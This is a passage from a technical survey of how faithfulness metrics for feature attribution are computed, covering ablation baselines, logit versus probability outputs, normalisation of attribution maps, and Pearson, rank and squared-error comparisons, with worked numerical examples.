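Researchers can instead train the original model to handle missing features. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes language models on text with randomly masked tokens, which did not reduce their accuracy. Models fine-tuned only on complete text did worse on fully masked text than always picking the most common class. The attribution and ablation scores can both come from the fine-tuned model, which avoids ROAR's main problem. However, the results apply only to that model, so the method does not help explain a model already in use.

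Researchers can also replace removed pixels with more natural values. Rong and colleagues fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise, which makes the shape of the removed area harder to detect. Their test, ROAD, needs no retraining and uses up to 99 percent less computation than ROAR. But the average keeps some of the information the researcher wanted to remove, and Song and colleagues found that smoothing the attribution maps improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

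Inpainting looks more natural still, but it adds a second model. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) imagine a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a researcher removes the snow, the inpainting model paints new snow, which makes the original snow look unimportant in the ablation score. If the researcher removes the dog, the inpainting model fills the gap with snow, and the evidence for "husky" may even grow.

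Removing only a few features at random keeps the input close to the original. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) argue that this is not enough on its own, because some models are unreliable even after slight changes and a fixed fraction of a large explanation is still a lot to remove. They therefore fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and never remove a larger share than they masked in training. The masks do not depend on any explanation, so they cannot leak information from one. But the result describes the fine-tuned copy, not the original model, and small removals miss joint effects that appear only when larger sets are removed.

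In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) add a faint copy of the attribution map to the image, without removing anything, and record how much accuracy falls. This hardly changes the image, but the test measures sensitivity to small changes rather than contribution to the output, which favours the plain gradient.

### How much the baseline changes the ranking

*Back to the Baseline* contains the broadest test of this question. Picard and colleagues applied 11 baselines to more than 20,000 explanations of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The baselines included single colours, several kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and images with part of their frequency content scrambled.

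They used deletion and insertion tests instead of computing r. The deletion test replaces pixels in order of attribution score, highest first, and records the logit (the raw score for the class) after each step. A faster fall in the logit indicates a better explanation. The insertion test starts with the baseline image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a faster rise is better.

Under deletion, the ranking of methods changed greatly with the baseline. Under insertion, it was more stable for the ResNet-50, but on average 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, as measured inside the network. For deletion, 80 percent of the score came from images closer to the training data. Of the 11 baselines, those that removed more information also produced images further from the training data, so none did well on both. The classifier also made confident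 predictions for images containing only a baseline.

As an alternative, they propose an image optimised so that the activations just before the network's last layer are close to zero. This image balanced the two aims better, but each model needs its own, and the optimisation may not find the best one.

The replacement value can also change which attribution method has the highest r, although the deletion rankings themselves do not carry over. Deletion removes pixels cumulatively in order of their attribution scores and uses only that order, while r also depends on the sizes of the scores and usually comes from ablating single features or random sets. Take a linear model with weights wᵢ. With a baseline of zero, the ablation scores are wᵢxᵢ, so gradient times input has an r of 1. If random noise with the same positive average is instead subtracted from every pixel, the average ablation scores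 are proportional to wᵢ, so the plain gradient has an r of 1. Picard and colleagues give a similar proof for deletion, but they add noise that is always positive. This reverses the sign, so the plain gradient would have an r of −1 and its order would be the worst for deletion, not the best as they state.

Tomsett and colleagues measured r directly for four explanation methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, removing 100 pixels from each photograph, one at a time. Replacing the pixels with random colours instead of the mean colour changed the average correlations and the ranking of the methods. But the averages were all close to zero, so the change in ranking may mean little. The large effect of the baseline in Gajewski and colleagues' tests is stronger evidence that the replacement value matters.

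### Logit, probability or a difference between logits

A classifier computes a logit for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes and a single logit z, the conversion is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is steep around z = 0 and almost flat for large positive or negative values of z.

Suppose the logit is 6, which gives a probability of 0.998, and removing three features one at a time lowers it by 2, 4 and 6:

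| Feature | Drop in logit | Probability after removal | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.881 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.498 |

Suppose the logit starts at 6 and ablating each of three features in turn lowers it by 2, 4 and 6. An attribution map of 2, 4 and 6 predicts these drops exactly, so r is 1 on logits, but it is 0.95 on probabilities. The second feature has twice the effect of the first on the logit but more than seven times the effect on the probability, because the sigmoid flattens near 1. If the logit started at 0, the same three drops would lower the probability by 0.381, 0.482 and 0.498, and r would be 0.92. Using log-probabilities does not solve the problem for confident predictions, since r is still only 0.93 when the logit starts at 6.

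Using the probability for both the attribution and the ablation scores may not help either. In the two-class case, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is the same for every feature. The gradient-times-input scores therefore keep the same proportions, and r stays at 0.95.

Removing pixels with negative attribution scores should raise the output, but a probability above 0.99 can rise by less than 0.01. The network that Tomsett and colleagues tested gave probabilities that high for 59 percent of its test images. When they removed the most negative pixels first, gradient times input and SHAP did worse than a random order, but both did better than random on the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less.

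Logits avoid this ceiling and are usually the better choice for checking how well a map predicts a model's internal evidence. Probabilities are closer to what a user sees. A clinician, for example, may not care about a large drop in a logit if the model's confidence stays above 98 percent. When there are several classes, shifting every logit by the same amount also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so removing part of the input can lower the logit for "husky" without making "husky" any less likely.

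The difference between two logits cancels changes that affect both equally, so it can be used to explain why the model favours one class over another. *GANMEX* produces explanations of this kind. Suppose a patch of fur adds 3 to the logits for both "husky" and "wolf", while a patch of snow adds 2 to "husky" alone. The ablation scores for the "husky" logit are 3 for the fur and 2 for the snow, but the scores for the difference are 0 and 2. An attribution map that exactly matched the "husky" scores would have an r of −1 with the difference scores over these two patches, so the attribution and ablation scores should use the same output as well as the same baseline.

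## Normalising attribution maps before the comparison

Many researchers rescale an attribution map, shift it or discard its minus signs before comparing it with ablation scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change r for a single input, but rescaling each map separately can change r if scores from several inputs go into a single correlation. Discarding the signs can turn a perfect correlation into a weak or negative one.

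### Why researchers normalise

Explanation methods produce scores in different units. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) gives three examples from image classification. RISE, which covers random parts of a picture and records the predicted probability, gives scores between 0 and 1. PolyCAM multiplies internal activations, so its scores can be any positive number. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and its scores are usually small and fall on either side of zero. When Mahlau and Nolde averaged the maps of seven methods without normalising them, PolyCAM's large scores dominated the average.

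Methods also differ in whether their scores can be negative. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values give negative scores to features that lower the output. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) points out that other methods give no negative scores. Class activation maps, which highlight the regions where a late layer's activations support a class, show only positive contributions. Attention maps show how heavily a transformer weights each part of its input, regardless of which class that part supports.

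A third reason to normalise is to fit the scores to a heatmap's colour scale. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, warn that normalising for the human eye is a different goal from normalising for a numerical comparison. A map prepared for a figure may therefore be unsuitable for computing a correlation.

### The common operations

Suppose a linear model has four features with ablation scores of 3, 1, −2 and 0. The third feature lowers the output and the fourth has no effect on it. An exact attribution map contains the same four numbers. The table shows this map after each operation, with its r over single features and over all 16 subsets of features.

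| Operation | Formula | Resulting map | r, single features | r, all 16 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | aᵢ | 3, 1, −2, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Division by the maximum | aᵢ / largest absolute score | 1, 0.33, −0.67, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Division by the root mean square | aᵢ / √(Σaⱼ² / N) | 1.60, 0.53, −1.07, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Z-score | (aᵢ − mean) / standard deviation | 1.39, 0.28, −1.39, −0.28 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
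| Min-max scaling | (aᵢ − min) / (max − min) | 1, 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Clipping to positive values | aᵢ if positive, otherwise 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Absolute value | aᵢ without its sign | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Conversion to ranks | position in order, lowest first | 4, 3, 1, 2 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Only the map changes here, while the ablation scores stay as they are, so the last row is not a Spearman correlation.

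### Why shifting matters only when set sizes differ

Division by the maximum and division by the root mean square multiply every score by a positive constant. Min-max scaling and the z-score also add a constant. In general, each score aᵢ becomes k·aᵢ + c, and the summed score of a set of n features becomes

Σ (k·aᵢ + c) = k·Σ aᵢ + nc.

If every set has the same size, nc is constant and disappears when the formula for r subtracts the mean. The factor k cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. All four operations therefore leave r unchanged for sets of any fixed size, including single features and pairs, whether or not the model is linear.

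When set sizes vary, nc is larger for larger sets. In the example, removing features 1 and 2 lowers the output by 4, and removing all four features lowers it by only 2. After min-max scaling, the summed scores are 1.6 for the pair and 2.0 for all four, so the map wrongly predicts a larger drop from removing all four.

For a linear model and all possible sets, r equals the cosine similarity between the attribution scores and the single-feature ablation scores:

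r = Σ aᵢΔᵢ / √( Σaᵢ² · ΣΔᵢ² ).

The formula holds because each feature belongs to half of the sets, independently of the others, and so contributes aᵢΔᵢ/4 to the covariance. Unlike the formula for single features, it does not subtract the mean score, so adding a constant to every attribution score can change the correlation. For the min-max map, the correlation is 3.6 / √(14 × 1.52) = 0.78.

A shift can also make a bad map look good. Suppose four features have ablation scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and a map scores them −1, 0, 0 and 1, which is exactly the wrong order. Over all 16 sets of features, r is −0.33. Min-max scaling changes the map's scores to 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and r rises to 0.58 because larger sets now tend to have larger summed scores as well as larger effects.

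Averaging the scores within each set instead of summing them would prevent this, because a shift of c would then add c to every average. But averaging causes other problems when set sizes vary, as the four-feature example with the interaction showed. It is simpler to keep the set size fixed, or to use only operations that map zero to zero.

Moving zero can also make a heatmap misleading. *Visualizing Results*, a page in the documentation of the attribution library Zennit, recommends min-max scaling mainly for colour scales that run in one direction, such as white to red. Zennit's default scale runs from blue through white to red, with white at 0.5, so the fourth feature in the example, at 0.4, would appear pale blue, as if it slightly lowered the output, although it has no effect.

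### Discarding the signs

Taking absolute values lowers r to 0.37 because the feature that most opposes the output is now scored as the second-strongest support for it. Clipping lowers r less here because it gives the opposing feature the same score as the useless one, which is a smaller error.

The correlation falls further when most features oppose the output. Suppose a researcher explains the logit of a class that the model rejected, and the ablation scores are 1, 0, −3 and −2. An exact map has an r of 1. Clipping negative attributions to zero lowers r to 0.73. Taking absolute values lowers it to −0.85, which would wrongly suggest that the original map was almost completely backwards.

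The order of normalising and taking absolute values can also matter. If the user asks for both, Quantus normalises first. With division by the maximum, the order makes no difference. But if a user supplied a z-score function instead, the first example's map would become 1.39, 0.28, 1.39 and 0.28, and r would fall to exactly 0. Z-scoring subtracts the mean from every score, so taking absolute values afterwards gives the useless fourth feature the same score as the second feature, which supports the output.

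Signs can also be lost before normalisation, when a pixel's scores are combined. Many explanation methods score a pixel's three colour values separately. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024), a study of classifiers that detect damaged barley grains, compares four ways to combine the three scores: their mean, maximum, largest absolute value and root mean square. The last two never give a negative result. Suppose a pixel's scores are 2, −1 and −1. In a linear model, removing the whole pixel would have no effect, and the mean is correctly 0. The maximum and the largest absolute value are both 2, and the root mean square is 1.41.

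Some methods produce scores without signs. An attention map that matched the size of every effect in the first example would be 3, 1, 2 and 0, but its r with the ablation scores would be only 0.37. One remedy is to take absolute values of the ablation scores too, which raises r to 1 on single features.

Taking absolute values fails for sets of features, because effects in opposite directions cancel. Removing features 1 and 3 together lowers the output by only 1, while their absolute attribution scores add up to 5. Over the six pairs of features, r is only 0.22 when absolute values are used for both attribution and ablation scores.

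Clipping can also make r undefined, because a map with only negative scores becomes zero everywhere. The code of MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, sets the correlation to zero for any uniform map and logs a warning. This keeps the program running, but any average over inputs then counts the undefined correlation as zero.

Discarding signs has changed the result of another kind of test. Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 that an explanation should change substantially when a researcher randomises the network's weights. Integrated gradients failed their test, which used unsigned maps. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test with signed maps, and integrated gradients passed.

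### Pooling scores from several inputs

Pooling means computing one correlation over pairs of scores from several inputs, instead of averaging one correlation per input. Rescaling each map can change the pooled r, because the scaling constant differs from map to map.

Suppose a model has ablation scores of 4, 2 and 0 on one input and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 on another, and the attribution maps match these scores exactly.

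| Treatment of the maps | First map | Second map | Pooled r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 1.00 |
| Each divided by its own maximum | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.61 |
| Both divided by the larger maximum | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 1.00 |

Dividing each map by its own maximum removes the correct information that ablations matter ten times as much on the first input as on the second. Z-scoring, min-max scaling and dividing by the root mean square would also give a correlation of 0.61 across both inputs, because each would make the two maps identical. The correlation within each input is 1 whichever method is used.

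Tětková and colleagues met the same problem when displaying heatmaps. If each map has its own colour scale, the strongest pixel in every picture gets the same shade, even when the scores differ greatly. They argue that scores from a single method should be comparable across images, so they use one normalising value for the whole set of maps. This value is the 99th percentile of the scores rather than the maximum, so that a few extreme pixels do not make everything else look pale. Dividing all the maps by it leaves the pooled r unchanged, as long as the scores above it are not clipped.

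Differences between inputs can also raise a pooled r when the explanation is bad:

| Input | Ablation scores | Attribution scores | r within the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | −1.00 |
| Second | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | −1.00 |
| Both pooled | | | 0.71 |

The map has the features in reverse order for both inputs, yet the pooled correlation is fairly high because all the scores are larger on the first input. Randomly shuffling the attribution scores within each input would raise the pooled r to 0.86 on average. A pooled correlation can therefore mostly reflect which inputs have large effects and depend little on which features within an input caused them.

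Dividing each map by its own maximum lowers the pooled r in this case to 0.15, which is still far from −1. Taking z-scores of both the attribution and the ablation scores within each input removes the differences in mean and scale between inputs. If all the inputs have the same number of features, the pooled r then equals the average of the per-input correlations, which is easier to compute directly.

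Averaging the maps of several methods raises a similar problem of scale. Mahlau and Nolde compared ways to normalise maps from seven methods before averaging them, using deletion and insertion tests on 2,000 photographs. Min-max scaling gave the best insertion score. Dividing each map by the sum of its absolute scores or by the square root of its sum of squares gave the best deletion scores. The second of these divisors differs from the root mean square only by a constant factor. The z-score came close to the best in both tests. Because the tests depend only on the order of the pixels, normalisation mattered only by setting each method's weight in the average.

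Tětková and colleagues make every map's scores follow a normal distribution while keeping the pixels in the same order. This stops one method from dominating the average. But it also changes the gaps between scores, as converting them to ranks does, so it can change Pearson's r even for one map and one input.

### What software and benchmarks do

By default, Quantus keeps the signs of the scores and divides each map by its largest absolute score before computing the faithfulness correlation or the faithfulness estimate. Both metrics return one value per input, so with a fixed set size this division has no effect on r apart from rounding.

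Quantus nevertheless prints a warning with both measures that normalising or taking absolute values "may destroy or skew information in the explanation" (*Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics*). An earlier version of the warning, shown in an older Quantus tutorial, mentions only normalisation, although taking absolute values is the greater risk to r. Quantus' *User guidelines* list both choices among the settings that usually have a significant influence on results. This advice suits a toolkit with many measures, some of which depend on scale, but it overstates the risk of the default normalisation by division for these two correlations.

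LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues, compares 17 explanation methods using 20 measures, on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. It keeps only positive attributions for every method, because attention and class activation methods do not produce negative ones. It also normalises each map separately, because some of the measures use thresholds or amounts of noise that depend on the map's scale.

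Clipping negative scores puts all the methods in the same format, but the benchmark then evaluates altered versions of the signed ones. A signed method gets no credit for identifying features that lower the output. For the faithfulness correlation on images, LATEC blacks out 224 random pixels at a time. Some of those pixels may oppose the prediction, so removing them raises the output, but the clipped map gives them a score of zero.

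The rule did not guarantee attention methods a good result. They took the last three of 17 places for images under the faithfulness correlation but came fourth, fifth and eighth under the faithfulness estimate, so the rankings also depend heavily on the measure.

When Klein and colleagues stored maps for LATEC with 32-bit instead of 64-bit precision, rounding very small scores produced some maps that were zero everywhere. Rescaling such scores before storing them may help, even though it doesn't change r in exact arithmetic.

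### Normalising for squared distances

Binder and colleagues divide each map by its root mean square. They developed this normalisation to compare maps before and after randomising a network's weights. One of their measures was the mean squared difference between the two maps. Without normalisation, this difference would be larger for a method with larger scores, even if randomisation had no greater effect on its maps.

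They chose the root mean square over the standard deviation because it measures distances from zero rather than from the mean. In the methods they studied, a score of zero means no contribution, while the mean score has no particular meaning. Dividing each map by its root mean square gives every map the same average squared distance from zero.

The mean squared difference between two maps normalised this way is

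2 − 2 × (their cosine similarity).

It is 0 for identical maps and 2 for maps with a cosine similarity of zero. In a linear model, this cosine similarity equals r over all sets.

Binder and colleagues also argue against dividing by the maximum when measuring distances, because the maximum depends on a single extreme score and tends to grow with the number of pixels. For scores drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the maximum averages about 3.2 in a 28 by 28 pixel map and about 4.2 in a 224 by 224 pixel map. Dividing by it would therefore make typical scores about a quarter smaller in the larger map, even though both maps have the same score distribution. Quantus includes their normalisation as an option, and its documentation also recommends it for comparing distances, not for display.

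Normalising by the root mean square has no advantage for Pearson's r on a single input, because dividing a map by any positive constant leaves r unchanged. It does help when maps are compared by squared error, but rescaling a map also hides any error in the overall size of its predictions, which infidelity would count.

### Choosing a normalisation

The choice depends on what the correlation should test:

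| Question | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|
| Does the map predict which removals within an input lower the output most? | Keep the signs and compute r separately for each input; no rescaling is necessary |
| Does it do so for sets of different sizes? | Keep the signs and leave zero at zero, so avoid min-max scaling and z-scores |
| Does it also predict which inputs have larger effects? | Pool the scores, using the original maps or one constant for all of them |
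| Does it find the features with the largest effects in either direction? | Take absolute values of both lists, and remove single features only |
| Does it find the features that support the output? | Clip both lists to positive values, and remove single features only |
| How far apart are maps from methods with different units? | Divide each map by its root mean square |

Comparing signed with unsigned methods is harder, because keeping or discarding the signs favours one group. Keeping them in the ablation scores penalises attention maps for lacking information that they cannot express. Discarding them everywhere gives the signed methods no credit for showing the direction of each effect. A researcher can compute r both ways on single features and check whether the same method comes first. If it does not, the choice between the two results depends on whether users of the explanation need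 to know the direction of each effect, as a doctor does when looking for findings that count against a diagnosis.

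## Choosing between Pearson, rank correlation and squared error

Pearson's r is highest when attribution scores rise in a straight line with ablation scores. Spearman correlation is highest when both sets of scores put the features in the same order, and squared error is lowest when the attribution scores match the exact size of each effect. The choice depends on how people interpret the attribution map. Shanklin and colleagues point out that people can read the same map as a prediction of how much the output will change, as a ranking of the features, or as a way to pick out the top few.

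Suppose that removing four features one at a time gives ablation scores of 4, 2, 3 and 3. The measures judge six possible maps as follows:

| Attribution map | Pearson's r | Spearman | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 3, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 8, 4, 6, 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.5 |
| 104, 102, 103, 103 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 40, 2, 3, 3 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 324 |
| 2, 4, 3, 3 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2 |
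| 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | undefined | 9.5 |

Doubling every score leaves the Pearson and rank correlations at 1 but raises the squared error to that of a map of zeros. The map 2, 4, 3, 3 reverses the order of the first two features, and both correlations are -1. Its squared error is still small because the four effects are similar in size and no score is off by more than 2.

Spearman correlation also works when the relationship between the two sets of scores is curved. For the confident classifier described earlier, a map that exactly predicted the drops in the logit had a Pearson correlation of only 0.95 with the drops in probability, but a Spearman correlation of 1. A rank correlation is therefore suitable when the map and the output are in different units, as long as converting between them preserves the order.

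### How one large effect can carry Pearson's r

Suppose five features have attribution scores of 10, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and ablation scores of 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The attribution scores are right about the first feature but put the other four in reverse order. Pearson's r is 0.80, and Spearman's rank correlation is 0. Without the first feature, r is −1.

Both lists have a mean of 4, so the first feature lies 6 above the mean in each and contributes 6 × 6 = 36 to the sum of products in r. The other four together contribute 4. If both of the first feature's scores were 100 instead of 10, r would be 0.999, even though the map would still rank the other four features in reverse order. Spearman would remain 0 because it uses only ranks, which would not change.

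But Spearman is not always the safer choice. Suppose the ablation scores are 20, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the attribution scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This map puts the last four features in the right order but ranks the most important feature last. Spearman is again 0, so it does not distinguish this map from the earlier one, which finds the most important feature. Pearson's r is −0.60 for this map and 0.80 for the earlier one.

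### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B

A comparison inside a large language model shows how far Pearson and rank correlation can differ. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. The model had to continue sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the right answer is "risk".

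Each head's effect was measured by activation patching, which here restores information instead of removing it. The pattern in the prompt was scrambled, and then the head's output was replaced with its average output on intact prompts. The effect was the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. A gradient also gave an estimate of each effect without a separate run for each head.

The estimated and measured effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a Spearman correlation of 0.60. The 20 heads with the largest estimated effects and the 20 with the largest measured effects overlapped by 95 percent, compared with 90 percent for the top 50 and 91 percent for the top 150. Two random sets of 20 heads would overlap by about 0.4 percent on average, so the high Pearson correlation does not come from one or two extreme heads.

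Pinier and colleagues conclude that the estimates are good enough for selecting important heads, but that the complete rankings are not interchangeable, probably because most heads have effects close to zero, so small errors in the estimates change thousands of ranks. In a separate test, they set the outputs of the top 125 heads (2.4 percent of the total) to zero, which lowered the model's accuracy from 71.5 percent to below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

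They then used the gradient estimates to pick heads in 16 other models, though they had checked the method on only one. The 0.983 and the overlaps are the relevant figures for picking heads. But they also correlated the ranks of all the heads in each model with a score for how closely each head's activity resembles human brain recordings. Weak heads count as much as strong ones in that analysis, so the 0.60 matters more there. These correlations averaged only 0.017, so more accurate ranks would probably not have changed their conclusion that the ranks and brain scores are barely related.

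### Features inside an image generator

A similar cause explains why the median r in *DifFRACT* was higher than the median Spearman correlation, especially for text features (0.76 against 0.56). *DifFRACT* split an image generator's activity into features and built graphs to predict how strongly one feature influences another. It tested 86 graphs, 51 for features in the image part of the network and 35 for those in the text part.

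For each graph, the 30 most influential features were removed from the original model one at a time, and the change in each of the other 29 was measured. This gave up to 870 pairs of predicted and actual effects per graph, all unsigned.

They attribute the gap to the range of the actual effects, which spanned three or more powers of ten. Pearson's r depends mostly on the few largest effects, which the graphs predicted well. Spearman counts all pairs equally, including those with weak or moderate effects, where two similar predictions could have actual effects that differed tenfold or more. In the text graphs, the large effects were tightly clustered but the smaller ones were especially scattered, so their Spearman correlations were lower.

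The paper attributes the order among pairs with similar predictions to noise, which understates the graphs' errors. Rounding may obscure the smallest effects, but for larger ones, a tenfold difference between two pairs with similar scores in a graph is an error in the graph. Because the comparison uses absolute values, neither correlation can show whether a graph represents a feature that strengthens another as one that weakens it.

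### When the few large effects matter

Pearson correlation emphasizes large effects, which is useful for finding the main evidence for an answer or choosing a few components to edit. Mistakes among features that hardly affect the output matter little for these tasks. Someone deciding which features to discard also needs to know whether any low-scoring feature has a large effect, and r can fall sharply if even one does.

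The same emphasis misleads when one large effect is easy to find. In the prompt with twelve news items, only one item contained the answer "blue". If the other eleven had small effects, an attribution method that only searched for the word "blue" would get a high r without using the model. Pearson's r is also a poor measure when people rely on the full ranking, for example to compare the fifth and tenth reasons for a diagnosis.

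A scatter plot usually shows whether r depends mostly on one point. Researchers can also recompute r without the largest effects and report both values. They should not just discard those effects as outliers, since they may be what the explanation needed to find. If all the scores are positive and span several powers of ten, as in DifFRACT, correlating their logarithms is a compromise. A tenfold error then counts the same for a small effect as for a large one.

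### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a mean squared error. Their measure, infidelity, is

INFD(φ) = E[ ( φᵀI − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ].

Here I is a random change to the input, x − I is the altered input, and E is the average over such changes. The term φᵀI is the sum of each feature's score φᵢ times the change in that feature, which gives the change in output that the explanation predicts. The term in the inner brackets is the actual change in output. Lower values are better.

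In this formula, φᵢ is an effect per unit of change, like a gradient. If the perturbation I replaces the features in a set S with their baselines, each feature changes by xᵢ − bᵢ, and φᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) is an attribution score aᵢ as defined at the start. Infidelity is then the mean of (Σaᵢ − ablation score)² over the sets. Using gradient times input as φ would multiply by the input twice.

Yeh and colleagues also allow other changes to the input, such as random noise, and prefer squared error partly because it is easier to optimise than a correlation. Sarpong and Commey note that the map with the lowest infidelity is a generalised least-squares solution, much like the coefficients from a linear regression of the output changes on the input changes. If each change removes a single feature, this map consists of the ablation scores. Many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity for a particular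 kind of change, so a test that uses that kind of change favours the corresponding method.

Smoothing can lower infidelity too. Averaging an explanation over nearby inputs makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, does not raise its infidelity. Sarpong and Commey see the real conflict as between describing the model at the input itself and describing it on average over the surrounding inputs used in the test.

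Infidelity is measured in squared output units, which makes averages over inputs hard to interpret. If one input has effects ten times as large as another's, the same percentage error on that input counts a hundred times as much.

### How infidelity relates to r

Write P for the predicted change in output and D for the ablation score. Now allow someone to correct the predictions by multiplying them all by a number k and adding a constant c. The smallest mean squared error they can reach follows in three steps:

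1. For any k, the best constant makes the average error zero, so c = mean(D) − k · mean(P).
2. The remaining error is Var(D) − 2k · Cov(P, D) + k² · Var(P), which is smallest at k = Cov(P, D) / Var(P).
3. Putting this k back in gives Var(D) − Cov(P, D)² / Var(P), which equals Var(D) · (1 − r²).

1 − r² is the share of variance in the ablation scores left unexplained after the best rescaling and shift of the attribution scores. That share is 3 percent for the attention heads, where r is 0.983, and would be 39 percent for an r of 0.78. Because r is squared, an r of −1 gives the same result as an r of 1, since multiplying a perfectly reversed map by a negative k corrects it.

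The mean squared error without any correction splits into three parts, where s is the standard deviation:

(mean(P) − mean(D))² + (s(P) − s(D))² + 2 · s(P) · s(D) · (1 − r).

Mean squared error is the sum of three terms, which measure errors in the average prediction, the spread and the pattern. Only the pattern term depends on r. The map 8, 4, 6, 6 from the opening table has an error of 9 in the average, 0.5 in the spread and 0 in the pattern.

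This also explains a result from the earlier function with an interaction. When pairs of features were removed, gradient times input and the Shapley map had the same mean squared error, 1.5, but r was 0.59 for gradient times input and 0.86 for the Shapley map. The best rescaling and shift lowers the Shapley map's error to 0.5, because most of the original error comes from predictions that are too low on average. The error of gradient times input falls only to 1.25, because most of it comes from one badly wrong pair.

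Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, derive the same link for ablation scores with a variance of 1 and use r as a training objective. They trained a small linear model to predict, from a larger model's attention weights, how much the larger model's written reasoning would change if they blocked its access to regions of an image. For each training example, they blocked 32 random combinations of regions and adjusted the linear model to maximise r. This training does not determine the scale of the resulting importance scores, although Kang and colleagues call them "calibrated". Predicting the size of a drop would require fitting k and c to some real ablations.

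### What r cannot see

The attribution scores 104, 102, 103 and 103 have a Pearson correlation of 1 with the ablation scores 4, 2, 3 and 3. On a heatmap that starts at zero, the four features would look almost identical, although removing the first lowers the output twice as much as removing the second. Removing sets of different sizes does little to reveal this mismatch. In a linear model with these effects, the correlation between a set's summed attribution scores and the drop in output is still 0.97 over all 16 sets.

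In 2024, two groups proposed measures that account for the size of the scores. Both were responding mainly to deletion and insertion tests, which use only the order of the features.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, introduced the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo. It works as follows:

1. Sort the pixels by attribution score, divide them into groups of equal size, usually ten, and add up the scores in each group.
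2. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean colour and record the drop in the probability of the predicted class.
3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score causes at least as large a drop, add the difference between their scores to a running total. If not, subtract it.
4. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences, which gives a number from −1 to 1.

Wu and colleagues object that deletion tests remove pixels cumulatively, so the effect of the lowest-scoring pixels appears only after all the others are gone. In their example photograph, the drop in probability stayed above 0.9 once the top 30 percent of pixels were removed, even for random scores. In larger tests, random scores did as well as some serious methods on the older measures but came close to zero on SaCo.

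The SaCo paper found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.22 between SaCo and the four older measures it tested. These low correlations show that SaCo measures something different, but not that it measures faithfulness better. The paper did not compare SaCo with the faithfulness correlation, which also removes sets separately and uses the size of the scores.

The number of groups affects the result. On ImageNet, the method ATTCAT came sixth of ten with five groups and second with twenty. SaCo also uses only the *order* of the ablation scores, and only differences between attribution scores. When the five features with the reversed order are treated as groups, it gives 0.5, between Spearman's 0 and Pearson's 0.80. For the map 104, 102, 103, 103 it gives 1, so, like r, it doesn't detect the added constant. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) has since applied SaCo to a model that estimates a person's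 pulse from video, but didn't check the measure itself.

Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) detects a constant added to every attribution score. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* that a feature's score should be proportional to its effect. Multiplying all the scores by a constant preserves their ratios, while adding a constant changes them. The insertion version of MAS restores the pixels of a blurred image in order of attribution score and draws two curves. The first is the model's probability for the class, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second is the restored pixels' share of the map's total absolute score. The MAS score is the area under the probability curve minus the area between the two curves.

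For a photograph of a warplane, the area under the probability curve was 0.992 for a variant of integrated gradients and 0.975 for guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients. Subtracting their respective penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 gave scores of 0.809 and 0.908, so guided backpropagation ranked higher. When Walker and colleagues added constants to maps, the MAS scores changed by 20 to 28 percent and the older scores did not change.

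Walker and colleagues also report that MAS ranks methods more consistently across images and when the baseline changes. Part of this consistency may be automatic, because the curve of attribution shares depends only on the map. A map with scores spread widely over the image gets a similar curve and a similar penalty whatever the baseline. Walker and colleagues treat such spread as noise, but a model may rely slightly on many pixels. MAS also takes absolute values, so it gives no credit for identifying features that lower the output.

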